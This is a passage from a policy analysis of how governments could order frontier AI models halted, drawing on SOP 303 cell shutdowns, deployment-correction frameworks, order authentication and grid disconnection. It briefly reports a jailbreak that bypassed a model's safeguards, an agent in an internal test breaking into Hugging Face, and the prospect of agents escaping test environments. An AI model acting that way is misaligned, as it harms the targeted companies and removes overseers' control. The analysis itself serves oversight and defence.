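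A playbook could go further than the courts do by requiring a written summary of the technical evidence with every order and letting a security-cleared outside expert examine whatever the government holds back. If officials will show the evidence to neither the developer nor that expert, they should be able to impose only a short, narrow restriction, because nobody outside the government can check whether the evidence is sound.

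## Who contacts whom, and with how much notice

An order backed by good evidence can still be communicated badly to the people who must carry it out. In June, Anthropic dealt with the White House, the Treasury and Commerce for hours before the written order arrived at 5:21 pm, and nobody had settled beforehand which of the three could issue one. American officials had a similar problem in 2005, when they cut off mobile phones in New York without telling the phone companies. The government then wrote a procedure for emergency shutdowns, which is probably the closest model for an AI playbook's contact rules.

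### From the New York tunnels to SOP 303

On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system. US authorities feared similar attacks in the tunnels into and out of New York, and shut down mobile service in four of them, including the Lincoln and Holland tunnels. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by NSTAC, the industry committee that advised the president on telecoms, records that neither the carriers nor the public had any warning. The shutdown "created disorder for both Government and the private sector" when people most needed to communicate.

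The National Coordinating Center (NCC), a federal office that works with phone companies in emergencies, held a conference call about the problem shortly afterwards. The committee set up a task force in August and wrote to the president in January 2006. It wanted a simple process for shutdowns in which officials would have the relevant information, the government would "speak with one voice", and carriers would receive only decisions the government had authenticated. It did not ask the government to give up shutdowns.

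Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), which the government approved on 9 March 2006, covers anything from one tunnel or bridge to a whole metropolitan area. NSTAC outlines these steps:

1. A state's homeland security adviser, the adviser's delegate, or an official at the DHS operations centre decides to cut service and sends the NCC a request.
2. The NCC confirms that the request is genuine.
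3. It asks the requester a series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary.
4. It notifies the carriers in the area, which cut the service.
5. Once the NCC determines that the shutdown is no longer required, it uses a similar process to restore service.

Dozens of officials can ask for a shutdown, but a carrier has to recognise only one caller, who also tells it when to switch the network back on. India limits how long telecom suspensions can last, whereas the published outline of SOP 303 mentions no limit.

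The outline is also unclear about whether the NCC can refuse a request. The requester decides on the shutdown and the NCC then asks whether it is necessary, but the outline doesn't explain what happens if the answers are poor. If the NCC can refuse, it is a check on hasty officials, but otherwise it mostly verifies identities and passes on messages.

One good question is whether the shutdown would stop the attack. The D.C. Circuit's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015) states that the London bombers set off their explosives remotely by phone. British investigators found that the bombers detonated them by hand, so cutting phone service would not have stopped them.

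There is little public evidence of how well the procedure works. Vice's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks* notes that early reports of DHS using it after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing were false.

### What the government kept secret

In July 2012 EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, asked DHS for the text of SOP 303, including the questions. Six weeks later DHS replied that it could not find the document, but it found one after EPIC appealed. The people who handle records requests aren't the ones who would run a shutdown, but it is still a poor sign that DHS couldn't find its own emergency procedure at first.

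DHS then withheld nearly all of it, releasing only a sentence about the document's purpose, some headings, and the title of an appendix with instructions for outside agencies. EPIC sued and won in the district court in 2013, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in February 2015. DHS had argued that anyone who learned the verification methods could impersonate an official and interfere with a shutdown or with the restoration of service, which could let a bomber keep the network running long enough to use it. The D.C. Circuit held that the freedom of information law lets the government withhold a document whose release could endanger lives, even if the government can't identify whose.

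The court sent the case back to determine whether DHS could safely release any parts. DHS published a fuller version that July. EPIC still took the case to the Supreme Court, which in January 2016 declined to hear it.

These rulings settled what the law allows DHS to withhold, but not how much secrecy a shutdown needs. DHS had a good case for hiding phone numbers, passwords and verification details, but a weaker one for hiding the questions about whether a shutdown is necessary. Knowing those questions might help an impostor prepare a plausible story, but the impostor would still have to pass the identity check. Security engineers generally assume that an attacker knows how a system works and keep only the keys secret. The published version of an AI playbook could likewise include the steps, the offices involved and the grounds for an order, and leave out the duty officers' names, numbers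 and codes.

Bankston (2012), writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected more broadly that no court reviews a shutdown under SOP 303 before or after it happens, and that phone users get neither notice nor a chance to challenge it. He concluded that shutting down wireless service is never right, even in an emergency. One can doubt that conclusion and still accept his objection to the lack of court review.

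### The shutdown in San Francisco

On 3 July 2011 an officer of BART, the rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area, shot and killed Charles Hill, a homeless man. A protest the following week disrupted several stations, though nobody was hurt. When activists planned another for August, BART cut mobile service in four stations for three hours, according to EPIC. Fordham IPLJ's *The FOIA Fight for SOP 303* (2015) adds that BART gave no prior notice and acted to stop the protesters organising. The cut stopped everyone on the platforms from making or receiving calls, including people who had not come to protest.

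BART shut off its underground antennas without going through SOP 303. It controlled their power, so its staff didn't need to ask a carrier, the state's security adviser or the NCC. Frontier models have a similar weak point, because cloud companies host them as well as developers. An official who fails to persuade the developer could call a cloud company instead, unless the playbook requires every host to accept orders only from the agreed office.

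That December, BART's board adopted a policy that allows a shutdown only on strong evidence of imminent unlawful activity that threatens safety. In March 2012 the FCC, the federal telecoms regulator, opened a public consultation on deliberate shutdowns by government authorities with *Commission Seeks Comment on Certain Wireless Service Interruptions* (2012). It does not seem to have followed the consultation with a rule.

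California went further in 2013. State and local officials there now generally need a court order to interrupt communications for public safety. If lives are in immediate danger and there is no time to see a judge, they may act first but normally have to apply to a court within six hours. An AI law could copy this rule, which answers part of Bankston's objection.

### Contacts that already exist for AI

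After the June order, Anthropic announced a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws. These arrangements should get a warning to an engineer at any hour, but Anthropic did not say whether the team could also take an order from the government or switch a model off.

Anthropic lists the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, Commerce and the national security agencies among those it worked with in the ten weeks before the models returned. It had most of these relationships before 12 June, and they did not prevent the confusion that day. It has promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks, but it doesn't say who those counterparts are.

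CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government testers before a launch. The staff and testers would be useful in an emergency because they know the model and each other. But they work together on a testing schedule, and nothing published gives them a role in carrying out a halt.

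The cybersecurity agency CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, after officials and companies rehearsed AI security incidents in two exercises in 2024. The playbook explains what companies can voluntarily tell CISA about an attack or a flaw and how CISA may share that information. It doesn't include a procedure for ordering a model offline.

Later initiatives have also focused on sharing information. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre where companies could exchange warnings about AI security threats. The executive order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic says it will join. Either could provide evidence for a decision to halt a model, but a developer still needs to know whose order to follow.

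### One office to send the order

SOP 303 separates deciding on a shutdown from transmitting the decision. This suits AI because different laws give halt powers to different officials. Commerce holds the export power, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give another halt power to DHS. A playbook can't transfer either power, but it can have both departments send their orders through one office. A developer could then treat a call from anyone else, however senior, as a request for information or voluntary action. In June, this would have settled whether the spoken 90-minute demand was an order.

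CISA is a reasonable candidate. The NCC is now part of it, so CISA already has some experience of authenticating emergency requests and staffs an operations centre day and night. CAISI was built for testing but knows much more about frontier models, so it could advise the officer on duty.

The transmitting office and each developer would exchange the names of a duty officer and a deputy for every shift. The developer's officer must have authority to stop a model without first reaching the chief executive. In June officials had to wait for Amodei to come to the phone. Cloud companies that host the model would keep a similar rota. Unannounced monthly test calls would reveal which numbers had stopped working.

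### Checking that an order is real

Several kinds of attacker could gain from forging a halt order. A criminal could demand money to call it off, a trader could bet against the shares of a company that depends on the model, and a hostile state could disable a tool that defenders were using against its hackers. Forging the message that ends a halt may be worse, since it would put a dangerous model back online.

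Such forgeries are realistic. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' data to hackers who posed as police officers making emergency requests. Some requests came from real police email accounts that the hackers had broken into, so a genuine address did not show that a request was genuine. In 2025 somebody impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls and messages to senators, governors and business executives, some of whom heard a voice that sounded like hers. Wiles was also among the officials who met about Fable 5 on 12 June, so a call from her to Anthropic would have been plausible.

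The usual defence against a fake call is to call back. The developer's duty officer takes down an order number, hangs up, and dials the transmitting office on a number exchanged beforehand, never one that the caller supplies. A second official there confirms the order number and gives a one-time code. The written order follows with a digital signature, which the developer checks against a key that the two sides exchanged in person. These checks need only take about ten minutes. Meanwhile, the developer can take steps that do little harm if the call is fake, such as saving its logs and waking the engineers who would carry out a shutdown.

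A call-back won't reveal whether a genuine official is exceeding his authority, so the written order has to name the official who decided and the law that gives him the power. It should identify the model and version, describe the required action and the users it affects, and give the deadline with its time zone. It should also include a short technical account of the danger, an expiry time, and the phone number of someone who can answer questions or change the terms. All this fits on about a page, yet Lutnick's letter had no detailed account of the danger.

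In the most urgent cases, the developer may have to act before a written order is ready. The playbook could allow an authenticated spoken order that lapses unless the written version arrives within, say, two hours.

### When agencies disagree

The published outline of SOP 303 doesn't explain what happens if a state adviser wants a shutdown and DHS opposes it. Such conflicts seem likely with AI. Commerce might want a model offline while another agency is using it to repair government systems, or an intelligence agency might want to keep watching an attacker who doesn't know he's been noticed.

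When agencies disagree about a halt, the developer shouldn't have to choose between them. A playbook could have the agencies take the dispute to one official, perhaps the national cyber director, who must decide within two hours. Until then, the developer would apply the narrowest measure that the agency asking for a halt thinks adequate. This gives that agency some immediate protection and the others a reason to respond quickly. If the two hours pass without a decision, the narrow measure would stay in place until it expires and would not automatically become a full halt.

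This rule would work only among federal agencies, and only if the president told them to follow it. It couldn't stop California from issuing its own order if the governor's recommendations became law. The state could agree to send its orders through the same office, much as state advisers send theirs through the NCC, so that a developer would at least hear of both orders from one source.

### How much notice to give

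Notice lets a developer look for a narrower remedy, correct a mistake in the evidence, and warn customers who would be harmed by a sudden stop. It also leaves a possibly dangerous model running. More people learn about the flaw as the notice period gets longer, and one of them may tell an attacker or a reporter.

A playbook could set three windows. No government has adopted these, and the hours are only a starting point for negotiation.

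| Notice | When it fits | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| None | An AI agent is attacking outside systems, or somebody is using a flaw to do serious harm | Authenticates the order, stops the danger, and discusses alternatives afterwards |
| 4 to 24 hours | Testers have reproduced a serious flaw, but nobody appears to be exploiting it | Builds and tests a narrower block, warns critical customers, answers the evidence |
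| 3 to 14 days | The flaw is hard to exploit, or a repair is nearly ready | Trains and checks the repair while customers arrange substitutes |

A company needs time to carry out even an order that comes without notice, as Anthropic did for its shutdown in June. An order that demands immediate compliance puts the company in breach as soon as it arrives, so it would be fairer to require the company to act as fast as it has in drills.

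A rough calculation shows how quickly the case for waiting weakens. Take the earlier invented figures of $200 million a day in harm and $30 million a day in lost use, and add a one-off loss of K = $20 million if the model stops without warning, from interrupted work and failing services. The developer needs t days to build a narrow block, whether or not the model is running meanwhile. If p is the probability that the flaw is serious, stopping at once costs K + 30t, and giving notice costs 200pt. When p is above 15%, notice is the cheaper choice only if

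t < K / (200p − 30).

The limit is about seven hours at p = 0.5 and about three at p = 0.9. Below p = 0.15, the expected harm is less than the cost of the halt, so giving notice is cheaper for any t.

If the block would take longer to build than the limit allows, the developer should stop the model first and replace the halt with the block when it is ready. The limit shrinks if news of the flaw gets out. If a leak doubles the daily harm, a limit of seven hours falls to less than three. The limit grows if a sudden stop would do more damage than is assumed in K, as it might in a hospital. The real numbers will be guesses, but the formula still shows that a developer can get longer notice by preparing its narrow controls in advance, since a short t is more likely to fall below the limit.

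The June jailbreak belonged in the second or third row, judging by the evidence published since. The first row would have been defensible if officials had solid evidence that a China-linked group was already exploiting the jailbreak, as some reportedly suspected.

Warning users is a separate decision from warning the developer. Attackers can learn from a public notice how long they have left, so in the shortest window the developer might warn only a few critical customers in confidence. Everyone else could get a notice when the halt begins, listing the affected service, how long the halt is expected to last and where to find updates.

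### Where the comparison with phones fails

The NCC's main job is to reach many carriers quickly with the same message. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the government could know every duty officer by name. Trust is easier to build in such a small group, but an official can also more easily pressure one company in private, and a developer that depends on government contracts or export licences may not feel free to insist on a call-back. The office should log every call so that someone can later check who asked for what.

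Phone shutdowns are also limited to a physical area. A passenger in a BART station who needed to make a call could walk upstairs, but Fable 5 was unavailable everywhere for more than two weeks. Halting a global model affects hospitals and companies in countries whose governments had no part in the decision, and SOP 303 has no step for notifying foreign governments, such as a call to Brussels or Seoul. A playbook should name who will make those calls, which should ideally happen before the model is shut off and otherwise within the hour.

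The biggest difference is probably in what the company can contribute. A carrier can't defuse a bomb, so it has little to discuss once it knows the request is genuine. DHS describes SOP 303 as voluntary, but a carrier has few reasons to refuse a short local outage. A developer often knows more about the flaw than the officials do and may be able to repair it, but it also stands to lose far more money by complying. The phone procedure is therefore a good guide to authenticating and transmitting an order, but it is much less helpful for resolving the argument when a developer proposes a narrower measure.

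## What an order covers and how it is carried out

On 12 June officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, and neither side had a smaller step ready to offer. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had listed such steps nearly three years earlier. It borrows from cybersecurity, where companies plan for the break-ins that their defences will miss, and sets out what a developer can do about a model that proves dangerous after release. The developer can restrict who uses the model, how often, with which capabilities and for what purposes, or it can shut the model down. It can also combine these measures and set some to start automatically.

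*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) described the measures as a spectrum and said developers need thresholds for using them, supported by continuous logging and monitoring. By July 2026 the idea had reached the U.S. House of Representatives in the AI Kill Switch Act, whose main section has the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in its title.

### From one account to the whole model

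The table lists measures roughly from mildest to most drastic. Speeds that don't come from a real case are estimates and assume the developer has built the control and practised using it.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts | Identified users or suspicious patterns of use | Service for everyone else | Minutes |
| Tighten a safeguard | Requests that resemble the reported misuse | Most other work, with more false alarms | Hours for a crude block; about two weeks for Anthropic's new filter |
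| Disable a function | One ability, such as browsing the web or running code | Ordinary questions and answers | Minutes to hours |
| Slow the service | Misuse that needs a great many requests | Light use, including a single dangerous reply | Minutes |
| Limit it to vetted users | Use by anyone not on an approved list | Work by hospitals, defenders and others on the list | Hours with a list ready; Mythos 5 waited two weeks for approval |
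| Return users to an earlier model | Whatever only the new model can do | Most customers' work, at lower quality | Minutes to hours |
| Stop the model | All use through the companies that carry out the order | Other models, and copies held elsewhere | Hours; more than four and a half for Anthropic |

Suspending accounts suits a case with a few known attackers, but it does little about a technique that anyone can read online. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the software firm MuleSoft has built a tool that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. OpenAI's procedure for its own agents requires staff to pause an agent when an automated monitor raises an alert, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A playbook could use the same default for its mildest measures,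 so that they start unless somebody shows they aren't needed.

A tighter safeguard eventually allowed Fable 5 to return. Anthropic sets its filters to block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. The filter it trained after the order blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more routine coding. Anthropic could perhaps have widened its existing filters on the first evening instead and accepted far more false alarms for a few days, but it is unclear how well such a crude block would have worked.

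Disabling a function suits dangers that come from an agent acting on its own. Removing web access, for example, limits which systems an agent can reach, but the model can still write attack code for a person to run.

Slowing the service works against bulk misuse. Suppose an attack needs 10,000 requests and one account can normally send 1,000 an hour. A cap of 20 an hour stretches the attack from ten hours to about three weeks. But an attacker with 50 accounts can still finish in ten hours, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the developer can detect that one person holds them all.

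O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping a list of approved users who keep access when everyone else loses it. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company caps requests from the public but exempts emergency services and energy firms. In another, the company cuts off approved customers too, because attackers might break into their accounts. Starting with such a list is easier than adding one later. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners from the start at the government's request. Anthropic, by contrast, had to win approval for a list of US organisations while Mythos 5 was already offline.

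Anthropic could also have moved users to an earlier model fairly easily, since Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. But in June this would not have removed the ability that worried officials, because Opus 4.8 could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. An official considering this measure should first test whether the older model lacks the dangerous ability.

Stopping a model entirely used to be less disruptive. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before many businesses had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues worried that developers would be more reluctant to withdraw models once other companies depended on them. Besides switching a model off, they list deleting it or physically destroying it as options. An emergency order shouldn't require either, because either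 would destroy evidence and leave nothing to restore if the order turned out to be a mistake.

### Naming the model

Lutnick's letter named two products. Product names are easy to understand, but the products named may not be the ones that pose the danger. Amazon had bypassed only Fable 5's safeguards, so an order aimed at the faulty filter would not have covered Mythos 5. Naming both makes more sense if officials were worried about the underlying ability. A name also goes out of date quickly, since a developer could release an update with the same weakness under a new number.

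Officials could define the scope by capability instead, but this can cover far too many models. An order against every model that can write exploit code would have applied to at least the eight other models that matched Amazon's demonstration, including one from a Chinese lab. A workable clause would combine a named model with a capability, such as "Fable 5, and any model with the same weights or weights further trained from them, when offered with the ability to run code". A developer that thinks a later version is safe could then submit test results and ask the government to exempt it.

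The words about further training matter because developers sometimes license their weights to other companies. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The developer doesn't control the resulting agent, so officials would also need to order the firm or the data centre to act. They could do this on the first day only if the developer kept a current list of everyone holding its weights. O'Brien and colleagues add that developers should reserve the right to restrict a model in their contracts, so that a customer can't treat a restriction as a breach.

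Cloud resellers raise a similar problem. When the controls ended, Anthropic reopened its own services on 1 July and promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". Restoring cloud access was a separate job from reopening Anthropic's own services, and shutting it off presumably would be too. The order should therefore list every host and require each one to confirm compliance. The government could check by sending a harmless test request through every route.

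### Agents and the developer's own staff

An agent may be halfway through a bank transfer or a software update when an order arrives. If the agent is not causing harm, the order could let it finish the current step, save its work and pause, but bar it from taking on new tasks. If the agent is attacking something, the host should stop it at once and repair any half-finished work later. In either case, the companies involved should cancel the passwords and access keys they gave it. MuleSoft's tool also blocks an agent's credentials after halting it.

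The June order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the filters. An order can instead cover too little, by stopping the public service but not a dangerous internal system. For example, halting OpenAI's public products in July would not have stopped the agent that broke into Hugging Face, because it was running in an internal test.

A sensible rule would let government testers and named staff of any nationality use the model on isolated machines to find and fix the problem. It would suspend other internal use only if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. If customers are getting past a faulty filter to misuse the model, there is little reason to stop the developer's engineers from using it to write code.

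### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans on 12 June because it had never asked for their nationality. The think tank R Street explains that users registered with an email address and that the company could also see their internet address. An internet address gives an approximate location, which users can disguise with a commercial virtual private network (VPN). Even an accurate location would not have been enough, because the order applied by nationality, banning a French student in Chicago but not an American in Paris.

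Anthropic often couldn't tell who was using its models through its business customers. A company that builds a product on the API sends its users' requests through its own account, and it may be the only one that knows who they are. O'Brien and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that developers would struggle to identify these indirect users without rules on identity checks and data sharing.

To comply the same evening, Anthropic would have needed four things in place before the order:

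1. A check of each user's passport or other proof of citizenship, matched to the person holding it. A US driving licence would not be enough, because foreigners can hold one.
2. A record of immigration status. US export rules generally don't treat permanent residents and refugees as foreign persons, so a French passport doesn't settle the question.
3. A marker on each account that the service consults whenever someone logs in or sends a request.
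4. A duty on business customers and cloud resellers to check their own users and pass the result along, or else lose access for everyone.

Checking hundreds of millions of people would take months and produce many errors. An error rate of 1% among 100 million users would put a million people in the wrong group. The developer would also hold a huge store of passport data that thieves would want to steal. R Street notes that the law requiring banks to know their customers does not apply to AI companies, so there is no existing legal system for these checks. Even a perfect check would not stop an American from forwarding a reply to a friend abroad.

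According to some accounts in mid-June, Fable 5 was already back online, and some of these accounts also mentioned new nationality checks. On 22 June, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) withdrew its own report of the model's return because it could not substantiate the claim. When Fable 5 did return, Anthropic made it available to users worldwide.

Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, so a playbook should probably not use it. If officials need to know who is using a dangerous function, such as advanced security testing, the developer could require proof of identity for that function alone and leave ordinary chat open to anyone. Approving organisations is also easier than approving individuals, because a hospital or a power company can take responsibility for its staff, and the government can check a few hundred institutions in advance. A list of approved organisations would have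 been far more useful on 12 June than a database of passports.

### Who controls each switch

A well-drafted order still has to reach someone who can carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues place switches at levels ranging from the chips and buildings up to the software and network connections through which a model acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", who controls the switch there.

The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the options include blocking internet addresses, restricting the API, disconnecting chips, and blocking the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. If an agent has left its test environment without anyone noticing, officials may need several broader measures at once, which would require several companies to cooperate. Feldgoise and colleagues acknowledge that their levels don't match real systems exactly,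 but the approach is practical. For each frontier model, a playbook could list the available switches, with each one's owner, duty phone number, expected speed and last successful test.

Responding to the June jailbreak required only the switches that the developer and its cloud partners controlled. Officials would have to consider shutting down data centers or cutting their power only if a developer refused to act or had lost control of the system.

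### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control system as a series of steps, with cutting the electricity as the last and least precise.

| Step | Who has to act | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Developer, or the company running the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the system and cancel its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud company | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
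| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or doesn't answer, and a court order takes time |
| Compel network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges, data centre operators | Officials must reach many companies, using legal powers that don't fit or that nobody has tested |
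| Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running |

They consider a mid-level emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on machines that officials can identify, but no developer can shut it down. If civilisation were threatened, they reason, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. They list five ways a power cut could fail, including trouble finding the machines, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

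The machines running a model are hard to find because running it takes far less computing power than training it. A given frontier model could run at many sites that are smaller and less conspicuous than the few enormous ones that could have trained it.

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid doesn't shut it down if it has backup generators, at least until their fuel runs out. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a heatwave, to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

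The legal problem is partly that the rules for the grid are old. Heatmap's *Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that they don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency. Their drafters didn't imagine a computing facility that could endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might also spend the crucial hours disagreeing about whether the developer had lost control.

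An agreement with data centre operators looks more useful than a new legal power to disconnect a data centre from the grid. Congress could grant that power, but this would solve only the legal part of the problem. An operator can switch off particular machines, whatever their power source, and leave other customers' machines running, whereas a utility can usually cut off only the whole site, which may also host a hospital's records. A playbook could therefore require every data centre that runs a frontier model to have a duty officer with authority to switch off the machines running it, and make disconnection from the grid a last resort.

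### What no order reaches

A halt order has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their framework because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" on such models. An order also does not stop the use of stolen copies, whose holders do not intend to obey it, or of a foreign company's model of similar ability. For example, the United States could not have ordered the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7 to withdraw it.

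Governments could try to control the chips instead. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says it would have to withstand sophisticated tampering, and countries with access to the chips would have to agree to require it. It would also not affect chips already in use. For now, officials facing a dangerous open model can mostly warn likely targets, help them repair their systems and prosecute attackers.

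A halt may be pointless if attackers can simply use another model. That was largely true of the June jailbreak, because other public models gave the same help. But this was partly the government's choice. R Street points out that officials left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone even though the same technique worked on it.

The objection is weaker when the halted model is ahead of the others. The best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so even a halt of a few weeks could let defenders repair the most important systems before attackers get an equivalent model. In June, one official gave roughly this reason for keeping Fable 5 offline. But a full halt also takes the model away from defenders, and in June many of them wanted it for these repairs. Delay is therefore a better reason to restrict the model to vetted users than to switch it off for everyone.

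A halt also reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, because anyone with an account can use a hosted model, while running a comparable one privately takes skill and expensive hardware. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and 50 of them could run an equivalent themselves. A halt stops the other 950. If each of the 50 does ten times as much damage as each of the others would have, the halt still prevents about two thirds of the harm. If each does fifty times as much, it prevents just over a quarter. The benefit shrinks further if a foreign company offers an equivalent model to anyone who can pay.

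Rep. Ted Lieu has a different reply. He said in a CNBC interview, reported by his office in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. This answers the objection when the danger comes from an AI agent's own actions. A person who loses access to one model can look for another, but stopping an agent that is breaking into a company's servers ends its attack no matter how many other models exist.

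## Keeping dependent services running

Stopping a model also interrupts the legitimate work people do with it. To limit that damage, somebody has to know beforehand who relies on the model and what they could use instead. Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 2008 financial crisis by making large banks plan for their own failure, so that payments and lending can continue when a bank closes. Events in California and Switzerland tested those plans in March 2023.

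### Businesses that lost Fable 5

Anthropic's customers had no warning on 12 June. Running sessions ended in errors and the service sent new requests to a weaker model, according to The State of AI, a small news site. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers still had a model they could use.

Some companies may not have known they were using Fable 5. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that some business software automatically adopts a developer's latest model. The firm suggested that clients search their systems for model names, aliases and routing rules that still pointed to Fable 5.

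The most specific complaint came from Legion Legaltech, an American company that sued over the order and has some Canadian software developers working from Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion's court filing called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A company seeking an urgent court order has to show irreparable harm, so its lawyers had a strong incentive to use those words. Fable 5 had also been available to the public for less than four days. *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, another Next Web article, repeats the claim that British hospitals were relying on the model. It doesn't name any of them, and few hospitals could have put a new model into clinical use that quickly.

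Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, thought Fable 5's short life had limited the damage. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that withdrawing the older Claude Opus 4.8 would have caused top-severity outages worldwide. He said most companies can't switch automatically to a backup model, and those that can haven't tested their prompts on it. Stamos was speaking from experience and offered no survey, but his reasoning is sound. The June halt is therefore a poor guide to how much disruption would follow from halting a model that customers have built on for a year.

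### Security teams

Stamos also organised the security professionals' open letter against the controls. Its signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, made a similar point in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, saying that defenders, unlike attackers, follow policy.

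The letter's main claims are in tension, because if other models can do what Fable 5 did, defenders could switch to them too. Stamos partly resolves this by distinguishing between tasks. He said many models could find flaws cheaply, but Mythos was especially good at writing working exploits and Fable had looked promising for automating security operations. If he is right, defenders suffered a real loss, though a smaller one than the letter's tone suggests.

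Bug-fixing figures also help measure the loss. Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of the earlier Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. The roughly 1,500 reported flaws still waiting could have kept those projects busy for eighteen days even if no more were found. Krikorian opposed the shutdown but agreed that people to sort and repair flaws were in short supply. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that security experts had been telling operators of industrial systems that they didn't need Mythos at all.

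The order also affected the government's own testers. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two anonymous people who said parts of the NSA had lost the model, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. If that is right, an order issued for national security took a tool away from people checking the security of government systems.

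### Allied governments

Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries were using Mythos to scan their own systems for weaknesses. Some ran health care, power, water or communications, according to a company statement quoted in Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban on foreign nationals covered these partners.

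Britain had helped to test the models but lost access along with everyone else, and it spent the following weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the few organisations with access to both models before release.

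In August, five US senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that companies and allied governments might hedge by adopting Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. Chinese labs also released strong new models that week, which could explain part of the rise.

In a white paper summarised in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski note that Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States might deny it the GPS signal. They doubt that a mid-sized country could do the same with frontier AI. They also see a weakness in relying on Chinese open-weight models as a fallback, because Washington might press its allies to stop using them, in which case the US government would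 control both a country's main supply and its fallback.

### A memorandum against off switches

One week before the order, Trump had signed a directive on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system their staff depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. The memorandum also gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors.

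Just Security's essay on the missing playbook pointed out that the government had made Anthropic shut off allies' access to a tool, which the memorandum forbids any vendor to do to the United States. Krikorian made a similar objection. The memorandum restricts companies and adversaries but lets the federal government approve a shutdown, so the order did not breach it. Allied governments have the same reasons to want a tool that nobody else can switch off, but they have no right to approve a shutdown.

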